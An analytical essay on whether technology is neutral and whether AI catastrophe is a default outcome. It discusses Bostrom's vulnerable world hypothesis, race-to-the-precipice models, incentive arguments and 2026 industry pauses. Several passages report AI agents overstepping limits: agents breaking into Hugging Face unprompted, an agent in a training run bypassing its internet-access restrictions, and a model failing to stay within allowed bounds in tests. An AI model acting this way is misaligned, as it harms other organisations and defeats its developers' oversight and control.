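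A defender of neutrality might answer that technologies that make harm easier usually make good easier too, so the effects cancel out. An exact balance would be a strange coincidence. Even if the effects did balance on average, a technology that doubled both the number of cures and the chance of human extinction would not be neutral with respect to the risk of extinction.

### What follows if outcomes depend on choices

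Even if technology were neutral in all three senses, and outcomes depended entirely on people's choices, we still wouldn't know the default path. People might choose well under existing laws, so that nobody needed to intervene, or they might choose badly. A box of matches is equally neutral in a nursery and in a house full of careful adults, but it is more likely to cause a fire in the nursery.

Choices can matter even if technology isn't neutral. A car that pulls to the left still goes where the driver steers it, but it drifts off the road if the driver lets go.

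People often use neutrality to argue against restrictions, but who is to blame for a harm is a separate question from how to prevent it. In *On Guns and other Devices*, Feenberg gives the example of the National Rifle Association, which argues from "guns don't kill people" that there should be no gun control. *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* describes a similar argument about inventions in general, that nobody should stop them because users are to blame for the consequences. Yet a government can hold a bomber wholly responsible for a bombing and still control the sale of explosives.

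### Amodei's argument from choices

Dario Amodei's case against the "grim cosmic dice" also depends on choices, but it doesn't assume that technology is neutral. He thinks AI, like the human mind, can do great good and great ill. He argues that whether somebody can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Well-directed AI systems can also help defend against careless or malicious ones. He therefore thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

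He founded Anthropic partly to spread such choices through the industry, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in December 2026 on his site, thezvi, that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz agrees that developers can make the risks much worse by doing their work badly, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones. But he finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why Amodei expects the company to find out and stop if it can't.

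Mowshowitz is right that the argument is missing a step. Even if the risk depends on what people do, the lowest risk they can reach may not be close to zero. Suppose that reckless development carried a 90% risk of catastrophe and careful development a 40% risk. The choice between them would matter enormously, but 40% would still be intolerable.

Not building superintelligence would almost eliminate the risk from it. Amodei rejects a halt, so he needs there to be a low-risk course even if someone does build it. The success of safeguards on today's models is weak evidence that such a course exists, because those safeguards may fail on much more capable systems. Even if it does exist, competition may discourage developers from taking it.

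### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The argument from choices is weakest when many people all have to choose well. Suppose that *n* people are each able to cause a disaster, and that each has a probability *q* of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is one in a million and *n* is a million, the chance of escaping disaster is about 37%. If *n* is ten million, it is about 1 in 22,000.

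The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalises from cases like this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks only luck has kept them from drawing a black one.

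Nuclear weapons show what he means by luck. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. If anyone could make a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, a government might close its physics departments, but sooner or later somebody would leak the secret or rediscover it. The government might then confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some, and many cities would be destroyed.

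The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This condition has three features:

- States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everybody opposes.
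- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

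Bostrom's baseline is much broader than a world where current policy stays fixed. A government that passed a strict new AI law would be intervening in the ordinary sense, but the world would still be semi-anarchic. Bostrom allows that narrower measures, such as letting only a few closely monitored firms synthesise DNA, could protect against some black balls, but he thinks protecting against others would require a change in the world order.

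He sorts the dangers into four types.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | So many people can cause mass destruction that some of them do | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause it | A nuclear war that favours whoever strikes first |
| 2b | A great many people each gain by doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than expected |
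| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that its users misjudge | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Type 1 depends on what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation whatever the consequences for themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and can't be deterred, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

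Types 2a and 2b don't require such people, because fear or money is a sufficient motive. During the Cold War, missile submarines made it practically impossible to destroy an enemy's whole nuclear force in one attack. If submarines had been easy to track, each superpower would have had a reason to strike first. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might create similar incentives.

He illustrates type 0 with an American nuclear test in 1954. The scientists expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. In 1942, other scientists had begun calculating whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and luckily they got that calculation right.

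Bostrom considers four remedies. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, which he calls *differential technological development*, is more promising. It can help even if people will eventually invent everything they can, because it matters whether the vaccine comes before the virus. But it doesn't help for long when protection is much harder to develop than the weapon.

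Another remedy is to change people's motives. Bostrom thinks halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how deadly a black ball would be. Suppose it lets one person kill anywhere from a million people to all eight billion, and each tenfold step in this range is equally likely. The range spans about 3.9 such steps. Halving the number of killers offsets a doubling in deadliness, which is only 0.3 of a step, so it prevents devastation in at most about 0.3 ÷ 3.9, or 8%, of cases.

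That leaves policing and global governance. For policing, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Software monitors the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send the police or a drone. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person each year, watching the whole world would cost less than 1% of its output. Governance has to be global because one country that refused to police its citizens could shelter the people who kill everybody else. Global governance would also deal with type 2a, where the danger comes from states themselves.

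Bostrom himself acknowledges that these remedies are dangerous. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views on everyone. If a destructive ideology captured a world government, the result might be irreversible. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

If the remedy produced a tyranny that never ended, that would be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom counts institutional designs and methods of organisation as technologies, so the Panopticon could itself be a ball from the urn. Yet it might never count as devastation under his definition, because the population and the economy could both survive it.

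He also suggests building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, since a type 1 danger might give only hours or days of warning. He concedes that even an idle system would make oppression more likely. It might also make more people want to destroy the society watching them.

Another objection is that no number of decades without a catastrophe would refute the hypothesis, because it specifies only "at some point" rather than a date. It also includes no probability that any particular technology is a black ball. Bostrom says the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, but he never estimates that probability. The paper gives good reason not to assume that governments can manage every technology after its invention, but it doesn't justify requiring everyone to wear a surveillance camera.

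### When the tool acts by itself

The neutrality thesis assumes that a person uses the tool. As the IEET post notes, autonomous weapons can kill people by themselves, even if guns don't. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 without any user telling them to. An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, and such a system can cause harm without anyone deciding to use it for harm.

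A defender of neutrality can trace such harm back to the developers, who chose the training methods and the safeguards. That keeps the claim that outcomes depend on human choices but gives up the claim that the technology is neutral. If a system harmed people because of how it was made, whatever its users wanted, then the system itself was dangerous. Similarly, a dog that bites people is dangerous even though the law may hold its owner responsible.

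People's choices also give them less control over AI systems than over simple tools. Someone who swings a hammer knows roughly where it will land, but developers choose a training method without knowing everything the resulting system will do. They can therefore choose carefully and still get an outcome that nobody chose. This can happen even if AI systems aren't conscious and don't deserve blame.

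### Problems of the technology and problems of the economy

In *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (August 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier makes a different distinction. He counts AI systems mixing up facts, flattering their users or falling for stupid tricks as technological problems. He treats who benefits from AI, who pays for its electricity, and whether it takes publishers' content and revenue as problems of incentives in a capitalist economy.

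Schneier's example is an AI assistant for doctors. It could give each doctor more time to listen to patients, or managers could use it to fire four out of five doctors and give the fifth five times as many patients. He says market incentives, not the technology, determine which happens. To show that AI needn't serve private profit, he points to Apertus, a Swiss model that public institutions trained on licensed data, using hydropower and public computers.

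The distinction helps match remedies to harms. Making the assistant more accurate won't save the four doctors' jobs, and taxing profits won't stop it from inventing symptoms. But many problems belong on both sides. Schneier calls flattery a technological problem but explains that developers choose to train models that please their users. Design also affects what managers can do. They can fire doctors more easily if the assistant can see patients alone than if a doctor must check every answer, just as a tomato harvester with electronic sorters needs fewer workers than one without.

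Schneier criticises proposals to pause AI research or have the government screen the most capable models, because they treat AI as a technological problem and overlook the social problems that govern it. He would rather tax AI companies adequately, enforce antitrust law and make them pay for their energy and environmental costs. These reforms might well spread the gains from AI more fairly. But a public laboratory with no shareholders could also train a system that pursued aims nobody intended, and taxing profits would not make it safe.

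## Testing the argument that incentives set the path

Schneier thinks governments could change the incentives that AI companies face. Other people think those incentives leave nobody, governments included, with much to decide.

Suppose ten boats fish the same bay and sonar comes on the market. One captain freely chooses not to buy it because he thinks sonar will empty the bay. The other nine buy it, the bay empties almost as fast as if all ten had, and he goes out of business before they do.

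The argument about AI has the same form. If a technology is profitable or useful in war, anyone who declines to use it loses customers or territory to someone who does. So the technology spreads no matter what any one company or country decides. If it is also dangerous, catastrophe could be the default path even though nobody wants it, as in the cases Bostrom calls types 2a and 2b.

### Selection by competition

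The political scientist Allan Dafoe set out a theory behind this argument in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He calls it *military–economic adaptationism*, the idea that economic and military competition limits how technology and society can develop together. The process resembles natural selection. Groups try different things, some gain an advantage, and the others have to copy them or lose resources to them. This can continue even if most groups dislike where it leads.

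Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, restated the theory in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He recalled a well-known saying that technology doesn't force people to do anything and only opens a door, and he answered that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

His evidence includes long-run patterns that nobody seems to have planned. The number of transistors on a chip has grown so steadily that people could predict it years ahead. Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war growth paths within a decade of being devastated in the Second World War. Farming spread even though it probably made the typical person less healthy and worse off until the Industrial Revolution.

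Farming is the most important of these examples because it suggests that competition can favour a technology that harms its users. The steady trends are weaker evidence, because a trend can be steady when thousands of engineers work to keep it steady, and they might have stopped if they had hated the results.

Dafoe also explains why so many scholars of technology reject determinism. A historian who studies how the bicycle got its shape finds rival designs, dead ends and arguments, while someone who compares whole societies over centuries sees a few trends. Both can be right at their own scale. A close study of the bay would record ten captains making ten decisions, while a chart of sonar sales might show one smooth curve.

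Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* offers some support for the military half of the theory. Based on a comparison of countries, they argue that competition between states makes leaders fear attack or coercion, and therefore more willing to adopt policies that speed up the use of new technology. If they are right, less rivalry should weaken that pressure and slow adoption.

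Dafoe is not a fatalist. He wants reformers to work where a change would last, and not waste effort where the system will cancel it out. He also thinks a lot depends on the ideas and character of a few people at critical moments, which is partly why he went to work at DeepMind.

Hyperdimensional's *On Technological Destiny*, a newsletter essay, reaches a similar position by a different argument. It says that no "we" decides where technology goes, since nobody steers humanity and humanity holds no vote on the matter. But it adds that individuals can still influence the direction, because nobody has fixed a destination. The essay is a fair warning to anyone who writes that "we" must choose, but it doesn't show that nobody can make a binding decision. A government could limit the captains' catch even though they have no collective mind either.

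### The same premise with a happy ending

Mechanize uses the incentive argument to support full automation. Its founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, begin with inventions that more than one person made independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The founders also note that the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials.

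They then consider the objection that people have stopped some technologies. The United States nearly gave up nuclear power, but they reply that the country had coal, oil and gas instead. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to prevent it. Human cloning is harder for them to explain. They argue that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that people have been able to do it for only about one generation.

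That leaves them with the narrower claim that people may delay or regulate a technology but won't forgo it if it offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. They say full automation offers such an advantage because, unlike a tool, it doesn't need a worker. Someone has to use a better vacuum cleaner, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

In *Technocalvinism*, written for the Cosmos Institute, Drago (2025) replied that a society can have an efficient technology within reach and not adopt it. The Aztecs, for example, put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. The Romans made excellent concrete, and then people forgot how to make it for nearly two thousand years. Mechanize could answer that the Aztecs had no neighbours with carts, and that a society with better weapons did eventually conquer them.

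Drago's example of renewable energy is more damaging. Fossil fuels once had no cheap substitute. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power before they could compete, and they became cheaper as people built more of them. So whether a technology has a substitute can depend on what people decided to invest in earlier. He hopes that AI which assists workers could become a competitive alternative to AI which replaces them, although he admits that he can't guarantee it. (He co-founded a company that builds such AI, just as Mechanize sells automation.)

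He also calls the Mechanize position unfalsifiable, because whenever people abandon a technology, the position's defenders can say that it never offered a decisive advantage. Someone could make the position testable by defining a decisive advantage beforehand, for instance as doubling a country's output within twenty years, and then checking whether any country turned down a technology that met the definition.

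Mechanize ends its essay by recruiting engineers, and Drago asks why it needs to if the result is inevitable. But one can consistently believe that an outcome is inevitable and work to bring it about sooner. Mechanize says openly that it wants to hasten automation, and that goal is what keller disagrees with.

keller, who accepts more determinism than most people do, points out that not all water is in the ocean. Some of it stays in mountain lakes and glaciers for a very long time, and the Amish still live much as they like despite the incentives of the modern world. Even a fixed destination leaves the route open. India, Canada and Australia were all going to become independent of Britain, but Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

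He thinks delay can do harm too. Holding back self-driving cars, for example, would lead to more deaths. But speeding up automation gives society less time to prepare, so he wants Mechanize to defend its decision to do so instead of pretending it has no choice.

The happy ending also needs its own argument, because competition selects for whatever wins, as farming did, which may not be what is good for people. keller worries that governments will treat people worse once they no longer need their labour. In an article from earlier in 2025 that Drago quotes, Barnett guessed that wages had roughly a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize has since argued that government support, investments and charity would keep people comfortable. Government support is a political choice, so the happy ending depends on the kind of choice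 that the argument began by playing down.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the incentive argument into a small mathematical model. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

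The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If *μ* is 1, the weakest possible team can tie with the strongest by taking no precautions while the strongest takes all of them. If *μ* is 10, skipping precautions hardly helps.

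Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This could describe a real laboratory, which may know its budget and staff but not how hard the problem is.

All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

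*s* = *μ*/(*ne*),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 1/5, and the chance is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, *s* rises to 1 and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

This last result depends on ignorance. Here are the chances of disaster from the formulas for all three versions of the model, with *μ* equal to 1:

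| Teams | Enmity | No information | Each team knows its own capability | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information increases the risk. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take more risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise. With two teams and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so even the strongest possible team takes only half the precautions it could.

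When every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level *s* depends on the gap *Δ* between the best team and the second best. The leader always wins in equilibrium, but it has to keep *s* low enough that the runner-up won't try to overtake. To draw level, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to *s* − *Δ*, and its success would then be worth *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose and still win, up to the maximum of 1. The leader can take many precautions when it is far ahead, but takes hardly any when the runner-up is close behind.

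More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. In that case, a weak, reckless team is unlikely to win against many rivals.

### How the model supports both sides

A believer in fixed paths can point out that restraint by one team achieves little. Take the two teams with full enmity and no information, each at a safety level of 1/2. Suppose one of them adopts complete safety and the other doesn't react. The careful team then wins only one time in eight, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 7/8 × 1/2, or about 44%. Much like the fishing captain, the careful team gives up half its expected payoff, which drops from 1/4 to 1/8, and removes only a small part of the risk.

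If both teams instead adopted complete safety, each would still win half the time, there would be no disaster, and each team's expected payoff would double to 1/2. Both would prefer this, but neither can trust the other to stick to it, because either could gain by cutting its precautions slightly. A rule binding both teams would therefore serve even their selfish interests, and it would change the outcome that their incentives lead to.

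Armstrong and colleagues suggest several ways to change the model's parameters. Teams could merge, which lowers *n*. They could share discoveries or agree on common aims, which lowers *e*. Funders could favour lines of research in which recklessness brings little advantage, which raises *μ*. A regulator could also require a minimum level of safety. If it enforced a minimum of 0.8 on every team, the chance of disaster in the model would be at most 20%, however many teams took part.

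The exact percentages depend on some strong assumptions:

- The first team to finish gets everything. Real AI companies sell competing products at the same time, and coming second can be very profitable.
- Every precaution slows a team down. In practice some safety work makes a product better, since few customers want an assistant that ignores instructions.
- Complete safety is possible. In reality some risk may remain however careful developers are.
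- There are no regulators, courts or customers, and the teams race only once, so they can't punish a rival that breaks a promise.

The first, second and fourth assumptions tend to make the race look more dangerous than it is, while the third makes it look safer. So the model is useful for showing which changes help, but its 50% and 80% figures are unsuitable as forecasts.

The model also leaves out a motive for racing that doesn't depend on enmity. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) imagines a developer who thinks AI has about an 80% chance of going well if it builds AI quickly itself, but only 60% if somebody else does. That developer would think it irresponsible to stop alone, even if it cared only about humanity. But five developers could each believe they were the most careful, and at most one of them would be right.

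### Why safety might pay

Many people expect incentives to push companies toward safety instead. Customers avoid products that harm them, courts make companies pay for damage, and a bad reputation drives away staff and investors. On this view, a reckless company would go out of business before it could win the race.

Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends partly on this. He says the pressure comes from recruits who turn down other companies and tell them why, and sometimes from customers and the media. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it. He thinks the leading company can pull the others up harder, but admits that a company that stays in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He also accepts that commercial competition does drive a race to the bottom.

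His evidence is mostly his own experience, and he has an obvious interest in believing that his company improves its rivals. Still, the mechanism is plausible where outsiders can see the practice and copy it easily.

Liability is limited as a deterrent to catastrophes because a company can't lose more than it has, and nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion. It would refuse to spend $2 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $10 billion of expected damage.

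Reputation has a similar weakness. A company that sells an unreliable chatbot hears about it within days, but one that takes a 1% risk of a disaster will probably get away with it and may even look clever. Market rewards for safety are therefore stronger for small, frequent and visible failures than for the rare and enormous ones that matter most to the claim about catastrophe.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) seems to accept that reputation isn't enough. He called for *pacing*, which means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work and institutions can keep up. He wanted companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and said some forms of coordination would need government support. He wouldn't need this agreement if the Race to the Top were working well enough by itself.

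### What AI companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the race model with full information, in which a leader is only as careful as its lead allows. It also shows that a voluntary pledge may do little to restrain a company when its rivals haven't made the same one.

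A dispute over military work was an even plainer case of one company declining and others stepping in. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes how Anthropic refused to allow certain uses of its AI, and how OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI quickly took up the work. xAI got a deal for the military to use its model on classified systems. But Anthropic's model was already deeply embedded in the systems of the government and its suppliers, so replacing it wasn't simple. A company that refuses may keep some influence while customers find it hard to switch.

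At first sight, OpenAI's conduct fits the other view better. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September an agent in another training run got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

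OpenAI also dropped its planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was allowed to do, according to a Reuters report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

The pauses put OpenAI at a disadvantage in a race, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the incentive argument. But OpenAI also had strong selfish reasons for them. Its agents had already attacked another company, and a further break-in could have led to lawsuits and lost customers. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a defective product. The pauses are good evidence that companies respond to failures they can see, but much weaker evidence that a company would stop because of a danger that hadn't yet embarrassed it.

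OpenAI's rivals kept going when OpenAI stopped. Musk's company released Grok 4.6 on 12 August (9to5Mac, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, August 2026). Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei had called for slower progress (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, September 2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, though with restricted access at first (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, September 2026).

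This looks like what happened to the fishing captain, but release dates are a poor test of how companies react to one another. A company that releases a model in September will have done much of the work on it months earlier. To find out whether OpenAI's pauses made its rivals more or less careful, we would need to know what the rivals changed in their training that autumn, and they publish little about that.

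Anthropic's delay is the most interesting case because it didn't follow an emergency. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident or credible worry about one had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it needed to.

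Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this a small first step towards limiting full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less human work each round.

Six weeks is a serious delay if Amodei is right that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as he says in the passage StanislavKrym quotes. If Anthropic were three months ahead of the next company, the delay would use up nearly half its lead. But six weeks may be too short to solve a hard alignment problem, and a company can keep improving the models it has already trained while pretraining is delayed.

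One commenter on the post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would use the same computers for the next stage of work anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Neither has shown what happened. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access much like an employee's. They might be able to settle such questions because they can see what the computers are doing.

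The delay also has a commercial explanation. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the announcement, and investors may value a reputation for care. If they do, the case supports the view that markets reward safety. Either way, anyone who argues that no company can slow down has to explain why Anthropic thought it could. It is easier to defend the claim that competition keeps such delays short, and a single delay of six weeks fits that claim quite well.

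### What a slowdown would do to the lead over China

Even if American companies slowed down together, developers in China might not. This is often the last and strongest argument from incentives, since a US law can bind OpenAI and Anthropic but not DeepSeek. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, tried to estimate how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down.

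According to the research group Epoch, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, measured by public release dates. ChinaTalk thinks the true lead is about two months longer, because American companies often hold back their best models for a while before releasing them.

The gap isn't wider partly because Chinese developers learn from American ones. They can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called *distillation*. They can also buy training data more cheaply after a few months, copy methods that have already worked, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk compares this to *drafting* in cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind the leader. It estimates that without drafting, China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

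Much of that estimate comes from IFP, a think tank. IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, including what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months.

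ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the government restricts what companies put into development, for example by limiting their computing power or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead this way, but probably not all of it.

A rough calculation from IFP's figures shows why. The American companies' 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months and amounts to four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3¼ months if all are worth the same. If the companies gave up half their computing power, they would still have eight times as much as the Chinese companies, but their advantage from computing power would fall to about 9¾ months. If drafting still won back six and a half months for the Chinese companies, the American lead would be about 3¼ months. Giving up three quarters would bring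 the lead to zero. The size of the restriction therefore matters a great deal, although drafting would presumably help a follower less once it had nearly caught up.

In the second kind of slowdown, companies keep developing at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. Suppose drafting is worth six months and American companies delay their releases by an extra six months. Chinese developers then wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the real gap may stay the same or widen. Customers would see a smaller gap, because they can compare only released models. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese ones.

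ChinaTalk itself calls the evidence behind IFP's figure for drafting useful but scarce, and other estimates vary widely. If Chinese developers depend less on American models than IFP estimates, a slowdown would hurt the United States more. The estimate also assumes that China stays short of chips. Smuggling or looser export rules could shrink the 16-fold advantage whether or not anyone slowed down.

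American companies are also trying to stop distillation directly. Anthropic says early evidence shows that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to its models through other countries, and some sell their users' conversations as training data. Users can also still see the steps a model takes when it writes software, even if the company hides the model's reasoning. If the safeguards work, the American lead should grow and leave more room to slow down. But delaying releases would then do less to hold China back, because Chinese developers would be learning less from released models.

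These figures count against the claim that any slowdown would give China the lead. They don't show that American companies would agree to slow down, or that they would use the extra time well. Delaying releases may not slow the race between them, since each could keep using its unreleased models to build the next ones.

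## Comparing predicted catastrophes from earlier technologies with what happened

People have predicted catastrophe from new technologies many times, and civilisation has survived. But in most of the famous cases somebody responded, and a claim about the default path concerns what happens if nobody does. That makes the record weaker evidence against the latest prediction than optimists often think.

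Suppose a doctor tells a man of fifty that his blood pressure will probably give him a stroke. He takes pills for twenty years and has no stroke. We can't tell from this whether the doctor was right, because the pills may have prevented a stroke, or he might never have had one anyway. To judge her warning, we would need to know what happened to similar men who didn't take the pills.

Warnings about technology need the same test. The relevant risk is the one without a response, *d* in the earlier formula, which nobody can observe directly once people have responded. Researchers can sometimes calculate it from known physics. Otherwise they can look at places that responded late or not at all, or guess if there are none. The estimates for five well-known cases range from a good calculation to little more than a guess.

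### The ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases were destroying ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancer and cataracts, and probably poorer harvests and fish catches.

In 1977 the US Congress voted to end the use of CFCs in aerosols by 1978, and companies such as DuPont dropped them from sprays to protect their image. In 1985 scientists reported large ozone losses over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC use by 1998, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete ban. CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade, according to *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*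 (Dugoua, 2023).

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and their production grew by 3% a year. In the simulation, 17% of the 1980 ozone layer is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The polar ozone holes last all year. Over the tropics, ozone in the lower stratosphere holds steady until about 2053, then falls to almost zero within five years. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn has more than doubled in a northern summer.

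Other researchers have estimated how much illness such losses would cause. *Protecting the ozone layer is delivering vast health benefits* (Hosansky, UCAR, 2021) reports an estimate that the treaty will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer and 63 million cataracts among people born in the United States by 2100. It also reports that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million American deaths from skin cancer. Worldwide, the treaty will prevent two million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030, or 16% of those that would otherwise occur, according to *Saving the ozone layer saved human lives* (The Conversation).

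CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and by thinning the ozone layer they let in more ultraviolet light, which damages plants and reduces the carbon they store. Young, Harper and colleagues (2021) estimate in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* that this lost storage would have added 0.5–1.0°C of warming. Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* puts the total warming from uncontrolled CFCs at 2.5°C by 2100.

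The weakest part of these estimates is the assumption that governments would never respond, even as CFC production grew 3% a year, or tenfold in 78 years, and people sunburned more easily. Governments would surely have acted at some point. A late response would have led to an outcome somewhere between the simulated one and what actually happened. That outcome might still have been very bad, because some CFCs stay in the air for a century.

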